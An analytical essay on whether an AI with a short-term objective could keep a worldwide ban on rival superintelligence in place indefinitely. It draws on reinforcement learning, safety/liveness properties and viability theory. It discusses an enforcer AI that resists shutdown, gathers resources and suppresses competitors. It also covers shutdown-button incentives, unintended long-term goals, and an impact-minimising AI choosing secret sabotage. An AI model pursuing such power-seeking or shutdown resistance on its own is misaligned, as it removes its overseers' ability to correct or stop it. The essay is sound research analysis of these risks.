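# Can an AI with a short-term objective keep a world order in place indefinitely?

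## The proposed enforcer and the case for giving it a short horizon

Several writers on the future of artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable AI system enforce a small set of worldwide prohibitions, usually a ban on building rival superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human at nearly every task) and a ban on weapons of mass destruction. A prohibition regime is such a set of rules together with the monitoring and force that uphold it, and the enforcer is the AI system in charge. The prohibitions generally have no end date, because the knowledge of how to build the forbidden thing doesn't go away.

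A separate line of work in AI safety concerns an AI's horizon, which is how far into the future its objective reaches. Some researchers would like powerful systems to have a short one. Such an AI would care about the outcome of its current stretch of work, perhaps an hour or a week, and nothing after it. It would gain little from long plans, or from collecting money, computers and influence that would only be useful later.

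The two ideas seem to conflict. The regime has to hold next year and next century, but a one-week objective would give an AI no reason to avoid a method that worked well this week and left the ban unenforceable the next. A long horizon removes that problem but brings back the danger that made short horizons attractive, because the AI would then have military power, a permanent mission and a reason to stay in charge. Whether this is a real dilemma depends on what the enforcer has to do and how people build and train it.

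### The night watchman

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) gives a fairly concrete sketch of an enforcer, which would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Neyman works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and he asks what humanity should do with aligned AI once it has it. The name comes from the night-watchman state, which Robert Nozick popularised in political theory. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its own monopoly on force, and does little else. Neyman applies this idea to relations between countries. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022. In Neyman's scenario, the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, conflict is escalating, and alignment is more or less solved.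 The rivals agree on a written specification of one system's duties, check that its training followed the specification, and give it the job of keeping the peace.

The night watchman's central duty is to stop invasions and mass-casualty catastrophes such as bioterrorism, while governments continue to handle ordinary crime. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail, and if the warning had no effect, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. This would require surveillance, which Neyman wants to keep as unintrusive as possible. He regards other superintelligences as the biggest threat to the night watchman's work, so it would either stop training runs that might produce them or audit the results. It would also improve itself so that everyone else could be allowed more capable AI over time, and it might earn the resources for this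 in the ordinary economy. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures fixed in advance. Its duties go well beyond a narrow set of prohibitions, and also include preventing premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced dictatorship, and extortion in negotiations between states. One commenter called these additional duties poison pills. Another suggested a much narrower force of AI investigators that would look only for self-replicating weapons, and whose memories operators would wipe so that nothing except the official report could leak.

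The arrangement has no end date, but a consensus of the world's major powers could amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman doesn't want the conditions to name the United States or China, since they may not be important 10 or 100 years later. He thinks of the night watchman as a transition, possibly to a world government that countries form freely. But a consensus rule gives every major power a veto over retirement, and a power that does well under the enforced peace has little reason to end it. One commenter added that the powers would be bargaining without war, the traditional last resort, so a lot would depend on what happens if the talks fail. Since nobody can put a limit on how long the talks would last, even an enforcer built for a transition should be able to do the job for that long.

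The duties differ in how far ahead the enforcer has to look. Turning back an invasion force mostly means responding to what is visible now. A training run may do no harm while it is under way, and the reason to interrupt it is what the finished system could do months later. Self-improvement uses resources now to gain capability later. Preserving its own integrity concerns the future almost by definition, since an enforcer that somebody will switch off tomorrow can still do today's work. The rules about space exist partly for the sake of people who haven't been born.

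An AI that resists shutdown, gathers resources, makes itself more capable and suppresses its competitors is also close to the standard picture of an AI that has escaped human control, except that the night watchman would have permission to do all of this. Safety researchers like short horizons because they take away an AI's reasons for such behaviour, but the night watchman's job would require it.

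### How long such a regime could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could faithfully pursue a wide variety of fixed goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One of the paper's example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The argument is a reason to take the word "indefinitely" almost literally.

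Much of the argument is about whether the things that ended past regimes would still apply. Leaders die, and their successors have other ideas, but software doesn't age, and an institution can keep copies of it all over the world. Stored data decays, but enough redundant copies make the chance of an uncorrected random error negligible. Armies and officials can turn on a human government, but AI systems that share the institution's goal would replace them. Systems that keep learning might drift away from the goal, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them to a tested state and having other systems supervise them. The institution would also need enough surveillance to stop anyone outside it from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

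Over such spans, an enforcer would probably have to survive a major natural disaster. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 per century for a natural catastrophe that wipes out humanity or ends civilisation for good. If that risk stays constant, it compounds to a 63% chance within a million years. They argue that asteroids and supervolcanoes do their global damage mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and that machines with nuclear power or stored energy could keep running until it clears.

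The assumptions are strong. AGI has to exist, and people have to solve alignment, though only a relatively easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, developers could use slow and expensive methods, and an AI enforcing a weapons ban could get some edge cases wrong as long as it stopped every egregious violation. The institution also has to start out with uncontested military and economic dominance, which it might get if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. They are less sure about alignment and drift. They claim only that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution whose goal they couldn't later change.

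Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution has a drive to maintain its own dominance, at least as a means to its other ends, and that it will try to hold on to coercive power for as long as possible. For a short-horizon enforcer, this matters more than the assumptions above, because it puts a long horizon among the premises. Their argument therefore can't show that an enforcer without such a drive would last, though it does make it hard to dismiss a million-year ban on the grounds that computers break or volcanoes erupt. It also leaves open whether every AI system must have the drive to persist, or whether the institution's rules and schedules could supply it while the individual systems work through short assignments. A dominant actor could even achieve stability in stages, first investing enough to expect a few decades of it and then using those decades to secure a few hundred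 years.

### Reward, return, episode and horizon

Defining a short horizon precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard definitions.

An agent acts in steps, and after each step it receives a number called the reward. The agent aims to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards from now until the end. An episode is the stretch of activity that the sum covers, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze.

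Some activities have no natural end, and then the plain sum can grow without limit. Sutton and Barto handle this by discounting. They choose a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so that the return becomes

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

When γ is 0, the agent values only the next reward, and the textbook term for such an agent is "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

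Suppose an enforcer with a faulty sensor earns 3 points a day for inspecting data centres. It can ignore the fault and keep inspecting, or it can spend the first day on repairs, which earns nothing, and then earn 4 points a day by inspecting more effectively.

| How later days count | Return from ignoring the fault | Return from repairing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first day (γ = 0) | 3 | 0 | Ignore |
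| Three-day episode, no discounting | 9 | 8 | Ignore |
| Five-day episode, no discounting | 15 | 16 | Repair |
| No end, γ = 0.5 per day | 6 | 4 | Ignore |
| No end, γ = 0.9 per day | 30 | 36 | Repair |

The repair loses 3 points on the first day and gains 1 point on every later day. Without discounting, it is worth making only in an episode longer than four days. In an endless task, it is worth making only if γ is above 0.75. The sensor and the agent's skill are the same in every row.

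Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, without ever reaching zero. With γ at 0.9 per day, a reward a year away keeps about two parts in a hundred quadrillion of its value, and a large enough reward could in principle make up for the discount. After an episode boundary the weight is exactly zero, unless the scoring rule itself counts later events. With current language models, the boundary accounts for nearly all of the shortening. In the usual set-up, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, an episode is one complete response, the reward typically arrives once at the end, and γ is commonly 1. Safety researchers accordingly use "myopic" more broadly than the textbook does, for any objective that gives no weight to what comes after the current episode or step.

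The textbook episode ends with a reset, and the next one begins independently of how the last one went, just as a new game of chess starts with all the pieces back on the board. An enforcer would get no such reset, so it would start each week in the situation left by what it did or neglected the week before.

An episode also does not have to be short. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that moves back and forth along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling over. This resembles enforcing a ban, because the aim is to keep something true rather than to get something done. In one version of the task, the episode lasts until the pole falls and the agent earns 1 point per step, so an agent that never failed would have an endless episode and an infinite return. People who want a short-horizon enforcer instead have in mind an episode that ends after a fixed time, whether or not the pole is still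 up.

### The training signal and the agent's own objective

In these definitions, the return is both the number that training pushes up and the thing the agent is trying to get. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) treats it as both when it describes the agent's objective in reinforcement learning as choosing actions that maximise average or discounted reward. What training pushes up and what the agent is trying to get are the same for a program that explicitly calculates returns and picks the action with the highest one, but this is an assumption for a neural network produced by training.

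Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the assumption that an agent trained with reward will want reward. On Turner's account, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever internal routines led it to recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that very different motivations can all produce behaviour that scores well in training, including the pursuit of reward itself, a collection of context-dependent habits, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

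Several enforcers could come out of training with the same weekly inspection score but different motivations. One wants a high score this week. Another has inspecting habits and not much else. A third wants there never to be a rival superintelligence, and inspects diligently because that helps prevent one. Only the first has the one-week objective its developers may have thought they were installing. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, gives an innocent-looking example of the same problem. An AI might acquire a version of "harmlessness" that includes minimising harm in the distant future, although nobody intended its concern to reach that far.

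### Why a short horizon appeals to safety researchers

Suppose, though, that developers could reliably produce the one-week objective. A short horizon would discourage many ways of gaining power because, like the sensor repair, they involve a loss now and a benefit later. An AI that breaks into a bank of computers, or talks officials into widening its authority, falls behind on its assigned task and risks getting caught, and it gains nothing if the episode ends before it can use the new power. Carlsmith accordingly lists an adequate time horizon among the prerequisites for the kind of power-seeking that people worry about. The AI needs enough time to acquire power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might find stolen computing power useful but have no time to steal it. How long is too long depends on how fast the AI can acquire power and use it. Work on shutdown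 suggests another reason to prefer an impatient AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet modest-looking conditions will often give something up to prevent, or in some cases to cause, the pressing of their own shutdown button, and that greater patience can strengthen that incentive.

Enforcement is an awkward job for an AI with a short-term objective. In an earlier report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith discusses the objection that only a very powerful AI that optimises for long-term consequences could stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AGI, because the task is so large and long. That is the kind of AI people fear most. He associates this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he gives it some weight, though less than they do. He argues that a task can need long-term planning in some sense without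 needing an AI with long-term goals of its own, provided that the people in charge can recognise a good next step when the AI proposes one and reward it immediately.

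## What makes a task long-horizon

The case against a short-horizon enforcer comes down to a short argument:

1. Keeping an order in place indefinitely requires acting for the sake of distant outcomes.
2. A myopic objective gives distant outcomes no weight.
3. So an agent with a myopic objective will not keep the order in place.

Premise 2 is true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. There, "long-horizon" can mean three things: the work goes on for a long time, an action takes a long time to have its effect, or the agent cares about the distant future. A myopic objective rules out only the third, so the argument works only if long work or slow effects require an agent that cares about the distant future.

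### Thermostats, oaks and dams

A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees for forty years without representing the future. It compares the current temperature with the setting and switches the boiler on or off, and the room responds within the hour.

Night guards could protect a museum for two centuries even if each of them only wanted to finish the shift and get paid. Someone else would have to hire new guards and replace worn locks, but the guarding itself is a series of short jobs with quick results. People can also do brief work because they care about the distant future. A volunteer might cover a single night because she wants the collection to exist in 500 years, and she would do the same things as a guard who only wants to finish the shift.

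A forester can plant an oak sapling in a few minutes, but the timber may not be ready for more than a century. A forester paid per sapling can still plant a whole wood while thinking only about Friday's wages. The landowner who set the rate presumably cared about what would be standing there later, or wanted a government grant.

A crew maintaining a dam does some work with quick results and some with slow ones. Opening the gates in a flood lowers the reservoir within hours, while clearing the drains that relieve water pressure under the dam may make no visible difference for ten years. A treaty inspectorate, whose work is closer to the enforcer's, also does both kinds. A site visit produces a finding within days, but training someone to recognise a disguised weapons plant helps only years later, if at all. The crew and the inspectors can do the slower work without caring about the year 2100,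 but somebody has to schedule and fund it as if it mattered now.

If premise 1 only means that the work never ends, it is true but doesn't rule out an enforcer with a short-term objective, since a long job can consist of short ones. If it means that the enforcer itself must care about the distant future, the examples of the guard and the forester suggest it is false. Slow effects are harder to dismiss, because a myopic agent will skip work whose benefits come after its episode unless someone makes that work count sooner.

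Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, makes a more general argument that being able to do long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. When he wrote this, language models did badly at large engineering projects and also didn't seem to want much. By wanting, he means observable behaviour in which the system keeps heading for some target whatever obstacles turn up. In an earlier comment, which a reader quotes under the post, he says that nobody can write out the full plan for a long project in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise, so something has to keep reasoning as the surprises arrive.

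This seems right about projects that meet a lot of resistance, and an enforcer would meet plenty from its opponents. But a system can be very persistent without having a target far in the future. A thermostat, for example, gets the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, even though its target concerns only the current temperature.

In the discussion under Soares's post, Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, and that one can test this by asking it about Y. Another commenter gave an example that fits Carlsmith's point about rewarding good next steps, in which an AI works towards an objective six months away while a person rates each hour's actions. The commenter thought this AI would be much more likely to want good ratings than the six-month outcome, and added that corporations seem to reach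 long-run goals in a similar way. The commenter acknowledged that hourly ratings might make the AI perform much worse. This could be a serious problem for an enforcer, because its opponents wouldn't accept the same handicap.

### Goals that are never finished

Researchers who design software agents have long distinguished achievement goals from maintenance goals, which have no end. An achievement goal is to bring about some state once, after which the agent drops the goal. A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true. A thermostat, as *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) explains, has to keep the temperature within an acceptable range. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) uses the terms "transient" and "invariant" for much the same distinction. Sifakis's example is a self-driving car, which heads for a destination while continuously avoiding collisions. He argues that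 an agent needs both kinds of goal, because preventing bad outcomes doesn't produce any progress.

Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, write these goals in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. With φ (phi) and ψ (psi) standing for conditions, the main forms are:

- ◇φ, an achievement goal: φ holds eventually.
- □φ, a maintenance goal: φ always holds.
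- φ U ψ, a maintenance goal for a limited time: φ holds until ψ becomes true.
- □(¬φ → ◇φ), a reactive maintenance goal: whenever φ fails, it later holds again.

A ban with no end date has the form □φ in temporal logic, meaning that φ must always hold. Neyman's night watchman is closer to φ U ψ, meaning that φ must hold until ψ occurs, where ψ is the major powers' agreement to retire the watchman.

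The reactive goal allows any number of breaches, each of any length, as long as the condition is eventually restored. That is acceptable for heating a room but not for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, because a rival that exists for even one afternoon may be impossible to remove. The enforcer therefore has to act before the breach.

Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, describe how a program can pursue a goal indefinitely. In their example, a Mars rover must always have enough charge to get back to base. Most of the time, this maintenance goal only requires the rover to monitor its battery. If the charge falls too low, or a look-ahead routine predicts that it will, the rover adopts an ordinary achievement goal, such as recharging, and returns to monitoring when it has finished. The indefinite goal therefore produces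 a series of finite tasks with pauses between them.

The rover's look-ahead has a limited range and isn't fully reliable. An enforcer's look-ahead would need to cover at least the time it takes to stop a forbidden project. Suppose a violator needs six months to complete the project and the enforcer can shut it down in a week. A reliable warning one week before completion would then be enough, although a sensible regime would want a much larger margin. A long forecast is compatible with a short-term goal. For example, a chess program searches many moves ahead only to win the current game.

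### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a distinction that shows more precisely which duties fit into short episodes. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, was looking for ways to prove that programs with several simultaneous processes behave correctly, and he separated safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. ("Safety" is a technical term here, with no special connection to AI safety.)

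Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) uses traffic lights to illustrate the difference between safety and liveness properties. The rule that the north-south and east-west lights are never green at the same time is a safety property. The rule that a red light eventually turns green is a liveness property, and a driver waiting at a red light can't tell whether the light is broken or just slow.

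Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a definition of liveness that captures the driver's problem. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. Let σ be a run, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite sequence of states and β any infinite one. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by any β also violates P.
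- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that α followed by β satisfies P.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, so a breach occurs at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. No finite amount of waiting can prove that a liveness property has failed, because the good thing it requires might still happen.

A pure prohibition is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite time. A ban on rival superintelligences is broken on the day somebody builds one, even if inspectors never find the project.

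This helps the short-horizon enforcer. However long the ban lasts, any breach falls within some particular week, so a weekly score can register it if detection is good enough. Lamport's method of proving safety properties is also encouraging. One of his examples is a buffer that holds at most b messages, with one process adding messages and another removing them. To show that the number of messages never goes below 0 or above b, however long the program runs, he checks that the program starts in a legitimate state and that any single step from a legitimate state leads to another, so he never has to reason more than one step ahead.

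An enforcer could work in a similar way, but "legitimate" would have to mean more than that nobody has broken the ban yet. A regime could lose all its sensors in the morning and still have an unbroken ban that evening. Someone can also make a breach unavoidable weeks before it happens.

A world without computers, or without people, would satisfy a bare ban, just as a car that never leaves the garage satisfies a rule against crashing. Any regime that people would want to live under also has other duties, and several of them are liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen, unless they are given a time limit.

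| Duty | Kind of property | Version with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a rival superintelligence | Safety | Not needed |
| Surveillance never exceeds the agreed limits | Safety | Not needed |
| Every alarm leads to an investigation | Liveness | Within 24 hours |
| Every lab halted by mistake gets permission to resume | Liveness | Within 30 days |
| The enforcer steps down after the major powers agree that it should | Liveness | Within 90 days of the agreement |

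Without the time limits, an enforcer could put these duties off forever and never be in breach. A time limit turns each duty into a safety property, because missing the deadline is a breach that occurs at a definite time. This works well if the deadline falls inside the episode. If it falls later, the failure shows up in a later episode's score, so an enforcer with a one-week objective has no reason to start early on something due in 90 days.

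Some duties combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and one of their examples has the form "until". For a transitional enforcer, the safety part is that the ban holds until the powers agree on what comes next, and the liveness part is that they eventually agree. It makes no sense to set a deadline for the agreement if missing it would end the ban. A short-horizon enforcer might enforce the ban well in the meantime, but it would have no reason to care whether the talks ever finished.

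### Bounded tasks and sovereigns

Yudkowsky approaches the problem through the AI's design. He explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he spent an afternoon writing principles for a limited AI as part of an online novel, and that a reader reposted the passage as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Corrigibility means, roughly, that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off.

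One of Yudkowsky's principles is to give the AI only tasks that are bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort they take. In the cautionary example, an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because nobody specified how long the cauldron had to stay full, or that a 99.9% chance of its being full was as good as 99.99%. In programming terms, he wants an AI that uses only "for" loops, which repeat a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which repeat as long as some condition holds.

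An AI built for tasks like these is called a task-directed AI, or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "genie". Its users give it short-term goals, and it can check with them before and during the work. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* contrasts it with a "sovereign", which does long-term strategic planning and directs its own open-ended operations. Enforcing a permanent ban has no set end, like a while loop, and Neyman's night watchman looks like a sovereign with a limited list of duties.

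An obvious fix is to have the enforcer work one month at a time, keeping the ban intact until the end of the month with at least 99.9% probability, on a fixed budget, and then stopping. But if the risk is independent from month to month, a 99.9% chance each month gives the ban only about a 30% chance of lasting a century without a break. For a 99% chance, the monthly risk would have to be below about 1 in 120,000. Whoever sets the monthly threshold needs to know this, even though the enforcer doesn't.

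Yudkowsky's list includes a principle about dividing work in this way. If a job breaks into stages of limited length, designers should perhaps use a separate instance of the AI for each stage, with no instance considering anything beyond the results of its own stage. He requires that each stage have a compact description of its final state, and that reaching this state make the next stage possible. The buffer's final state can be described in a line of algebra, but for a worldwide ban, somebody would have to write down what a regime in good order looks like. Yudkowsky says that whether designers can divide a job this way depends on what they are trying to do.

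### An order to shut down unsafe AI projects

Alignment researchers have discussed a hard example that falls between a task and a permanent job. In it, the operators of a task-directed AI order it to give them the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, while disturbing the existing world order as little as possible.

Part of this task is an ordinary achievement goal, since the AI could build a tool that finds and disables unsafe projects, hand it over and stop. Keeping the tool effective is a maintenance goal, because developers will hide their data centres and look for methods that need less computing power, and some will try to steal the tool. The phrase "for the foreseeable future" sets no point at which the AI can stop responding to these efforts, so it adds a while loop to the task.

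The AI is ordered to preserve the operators' ability to shut down projects. The operators would decide which projects to stop, so the concern for the distant future could stay with them. They would also have the power to halt anybody's research, which is itself dangerous. The ability is easy to state as a safety property, namely that the operators have it every day. The requirement that a project stop whenever they order it to is a liveness property unless it includes a time limit.

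The clause about disturbing the world as little as possible is the most awkward part because it ranks histories, whereas a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense divides them into those that satisfy it and those that don't. An AI can always put more effort into finding a higher-ranked history. Yudkowsky warns against this sort of instruction in his list. An AI ordered to minimise its impact might try to freeze the whole universe, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, so that the cure has fewer consequences.

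The ranking also depends on when people measure the disturbance. Secret sabotage might disturb the world less than public negotiations in the first month but far more over ten years, once the victims find out. An AI with a one-month objective would choose the sabotage.

A bounded version of the order would set a limit on disruption, an expiry date for the tool and a procedure for renewing it. The operators would then have the long-term part of the job, which is to renew the order on time and work out whether the tool still does what they need.

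### Upkeep that pays off later

Premise 1 is strongest when applied to upkeep. An enforcer has to replace ageing satellites, develop better ways of investigating, and study new routes to the forbidden technology before anyone uses them. Like the sensor repair, all of this uses resources now and brings benefits later.

People can schedule the upkeep when they understand how things decay. Engineers know roughly how fast drains clog, so they can set a date for cleaning them and pay the crew for the cleaning itself. Adaptive opponents are less predictable, and Soares's point about surprises is strong here. A list drawn up at the start won't be enough, so someone or something has to keep working out which current investments will matter in five years.

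A more defensible premise is that a lasting order needs some part of the arrangement to give weight to later outcomes. That part might be the enforcer, the people who supervise it or the rule that scores its work. This premise doesn't support the conclusion about myopic agents in every case, but it does for a myopic enforcer that has no supervision and is scored by a rule that ignores later outcomes. A dam crew whose pay depended only on whether the dam was standing each Friday would neglect the drains, and might still collect full pay for years.

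## How a permanent rule can be kept one short step at a time

The dam's owner could fix the crew's incentives by paying them each Friday only if the dam was standing and in good enough condition for a competent crew to keep it standing from then on. The crew would then clear the drains before it was too late, even if none of them ever thought past the weekend. A closing condition is a requirement like this one, on the state of the world at the end of an episode.

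The same approach works for an enforcer. Suppose somebody can identify every state of the world from which a ban can still be kept forever. An enforcer that looks only one month ahead will then keep the ban forever if it always takes an action that leaves the world in one of those states. This takes a few lines to prove, but identifying the states is hard.

### The safe set and the one-step result

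The safe set consists of the states from which it is still possible to keep the rule forever. Control theorists call it the viability kernel, a term from the viability theory that the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) contrasts this theory with optimal control, in which a decision-maker scores each possible future and commits to the best one at the start. That requires information about the future, which nobody has for an economy or an ecosystem. Viability theory requires only that the system satisfy certain constraints at every moment, and the regulator can choose each action by looking at the present state. The publisher's summary of Aubin's book *Viability Theory* (2009) describes the techniques as "myopic optimization methods".

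Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, give the definition for systems that move in steps, such as months or fishing seasons. In slightly simplified form, let s be the state of the world, a an action, f(s, a) the state that follows, and K the set of states in which nobody has broken the rule. The safe set V contains every state s₀ in K for which there is an endless sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … such that all the later states

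s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), s₃ = f(s₂, a₂), …

are in K as well.

The one-step result follows in two moves:

1. From any state in V, at least one action leads to another state in V. By definition, some endless sequence of actions keeps the rule from s₀. Once the agent has taken the first of these actions, the rest of the sequence still keeps the rule from s₁, so s₁ is in V too.
2. An agent that starts in V and always picks an action leading back into V will therefore never run out of such actions. Every state it passes through is in V, and V lies inside K, so it never breaks the rule.

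An action that leads out of V is always a mistake, even if nothing goes wrong for months, because no later sequence of actions can then keep the rule forever. The one-step test therefore allows exactly the actions compatible with a permanent rule. Defining a "legitimate" state as a state in V also fills the gap in applying Lamport's method to a ban.

The second move also works if the enforcer replaces V with a smaller set inside K, as long as every state in the smaller set has an action that leads back into it. The enforcer can therefore use a cautious underestimate of V, though this rules out some harmless actions.

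Ocaña Anaya and colleagues apply the idea to hake and anchovy off Peru. They want each stock to stay above a minimum every year, and each catch to stay above its own minimum because people depend on the fishing. Under certain assumptions about growth, including that neither stock shrinks when both stocks and catches are at their minimums, the safe set consists of the stocks from which the smallest acceptable catches would leave both species above their minimums a year later. A manager who keeps the stocks in that set each year will meet all the requirements forever without making a long-term plan.

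### Opponents and memory

Unlike fish under a quota system, an enforcer's opponents would look for ways around the rules. Computer scientists study this kind of problem as a safety game. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes a version in which two players move a token around a network of positions, and the first player wins if the token never touches certain bad positions. The safe set then contains the positions from which the first player can avoid the bad ones whatever the opponent does. The one-step test also becomes stricter, because the enforcer needs an action that keeps the game in the safe set however the opponent replies.

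The conclusion still holds after this change. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) explains that a strategy wins exactly when it never lets the token leave the winning set. The first player also needs no memory, since the current position is enough to choose a good move. An AI inspector whose operators wiped its memory every night, as one of Neyman's commenters suggested, could in principle play perfectly if it could see the whole position each morning.

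To enforce some rules, an AI has to remember past events. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) covers rules that forbid certain sequences of events, and works out how much a player has to remember to obey them. A limit of three raids per country per year is a rule of this kind, though the count could be kept in a public register instead of the AI's memory. Secret projects make memory more important, because the enforcer can't see the whole position. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) handles hidden information by turning the game into one whose positions are the player's possible memories, and applying the one-step test to them. An enforcer looking for hidden laboratories would therefore need good records, but not a goal about the distant future.

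### Suppress or repair

A small example shows how much depends on the closing condition. A forbidden project stands at stage x, and reaching stage 6 is a breach. The enforcer has a capacity c of 0, 1 or 2. Each month it does one of two things:

- It suppresses the project, so that x becomes max(0, x − c) + 1 and c falls by 1, to no less than 0.
- It repairs its own capacity, so that x rises by 1 and c becomes 2.

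The project advances one stage every month. Suppression first sets it back one stage for each unit of the enforcer's capacity, but also reduces that capacity.

To find the safe set, we start with all 18 states short of a breach and repeatedly remove any state where every action leads to a breach or to a state already removed. The first pass removes stage 5 with no capacity, because both actions lead to stage 6, which is a breach. The second removes stage 5 with capacity 1, because repairing leads to a breach and suppressing leads to the state just removed. A third pass removes nothing. The safe set is the 16 remaining states, which have x ≤ 5 when c is 2 and x ≤ 4 when c is 0 or 1.

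Ocaña Anaya and colleagues describe this general procedure. Each pass leaves only the states from which the enforcer can last one month longer. If a pass removes nothing, the enforcer can last forever from any of the remaining states. The result fits in a small table of permitted actions.

| Capacity | Stage 3 or lower | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either action | Either action | Suppress |
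| 1 | Either action | Either action | Too late: breach within two months |
| 0 | Either action | Repair | Too late: breach next month |

Suppose the project is at stage 4 and capacity is 0. The project moves to stage 5 whether the enforcer suppresses or repairs, but repairing raises capacity to 2, while suppressing leaves it at 0. Neither action leads to a breach this month, so both get the same score under "no breach this month". If suppressing takes even slightly less effort, the enforcer will suppress, and a breach next month becomes unavoidable. The enforcer will repair if it is scored on "end the month in the safe set", because stage 5 is in the safe set with capacity 2 but not with capacity 0.

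Both scores cover a single month, so the enforcer needs no more patience to satisfy the second than the first. The foresight is needed to compute the set instead. Whoever worked out the table had to follow each action's consequences until nothing changed any more, and would have to do so again if the rules of the game changed.

The safe set still has a weakness as a closing condition that appears over a longer run. The next table follows three enforcers that start at stage 0 with capacity 2. All three suppress whenever their score allows it, because that uses fewer resources. The third must end each month in a smaller set, where the project is no higher than stage 2 when capacity is 2 and no higher than stage 1 otherwise.

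| Stage at the end of month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breach this month | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Breach | | |
| End in the safe set | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| End in the smaller set | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first enforcer gets a perfect score for six months and then loses the ban. The second never loses the ban, but it lets the project reach the edge of the safe set and keeps it there forever, repairing one month in three. The third repairs as often as the second but starts in month 3 instead of month 6.

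The second enforcer has therefore avoided a single repair, and the project is now permanently three stages closer to completion. The enforcer can't regain the lost ground later, because a full cycle of repair and suppression only cancels the progress the project makes during that cycle. The difference doesn't matter if the model is exactly right, but it matters a lot if the model is slightly wrong.

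### Keeping a margin

Aubin observed in a 1982 paper that a system is more robust the further it is from the edge of the permitted region. Well inside the region, a regulator can keep doing what it was doing. It has to find a new action only when the system reaches the edge and is about to cross. This suits an enforcer with a short horizon, but it depends on the system changing smoothly. If the world changes in monthly steps, it can go from acceptable to hopeless in one step, without stopping at the edge.

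*Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) gives an example of how differently a system can behave when it changes in steps rather than continuously. A quantity that follows the continuous growth law x′ = rx(1 − x) and starts between 0 and 1 stays there for every r of at least 0. In the stepwise version, xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), nearly every starting value eventually leaves that interval when r is above 4. The safe set, meaning the starting values that never leave, shrinks to a Cantor set, which contains no unbroken stretch of the line. An enforcer that acts once a month therefore needs a safe set computed for monthly action.

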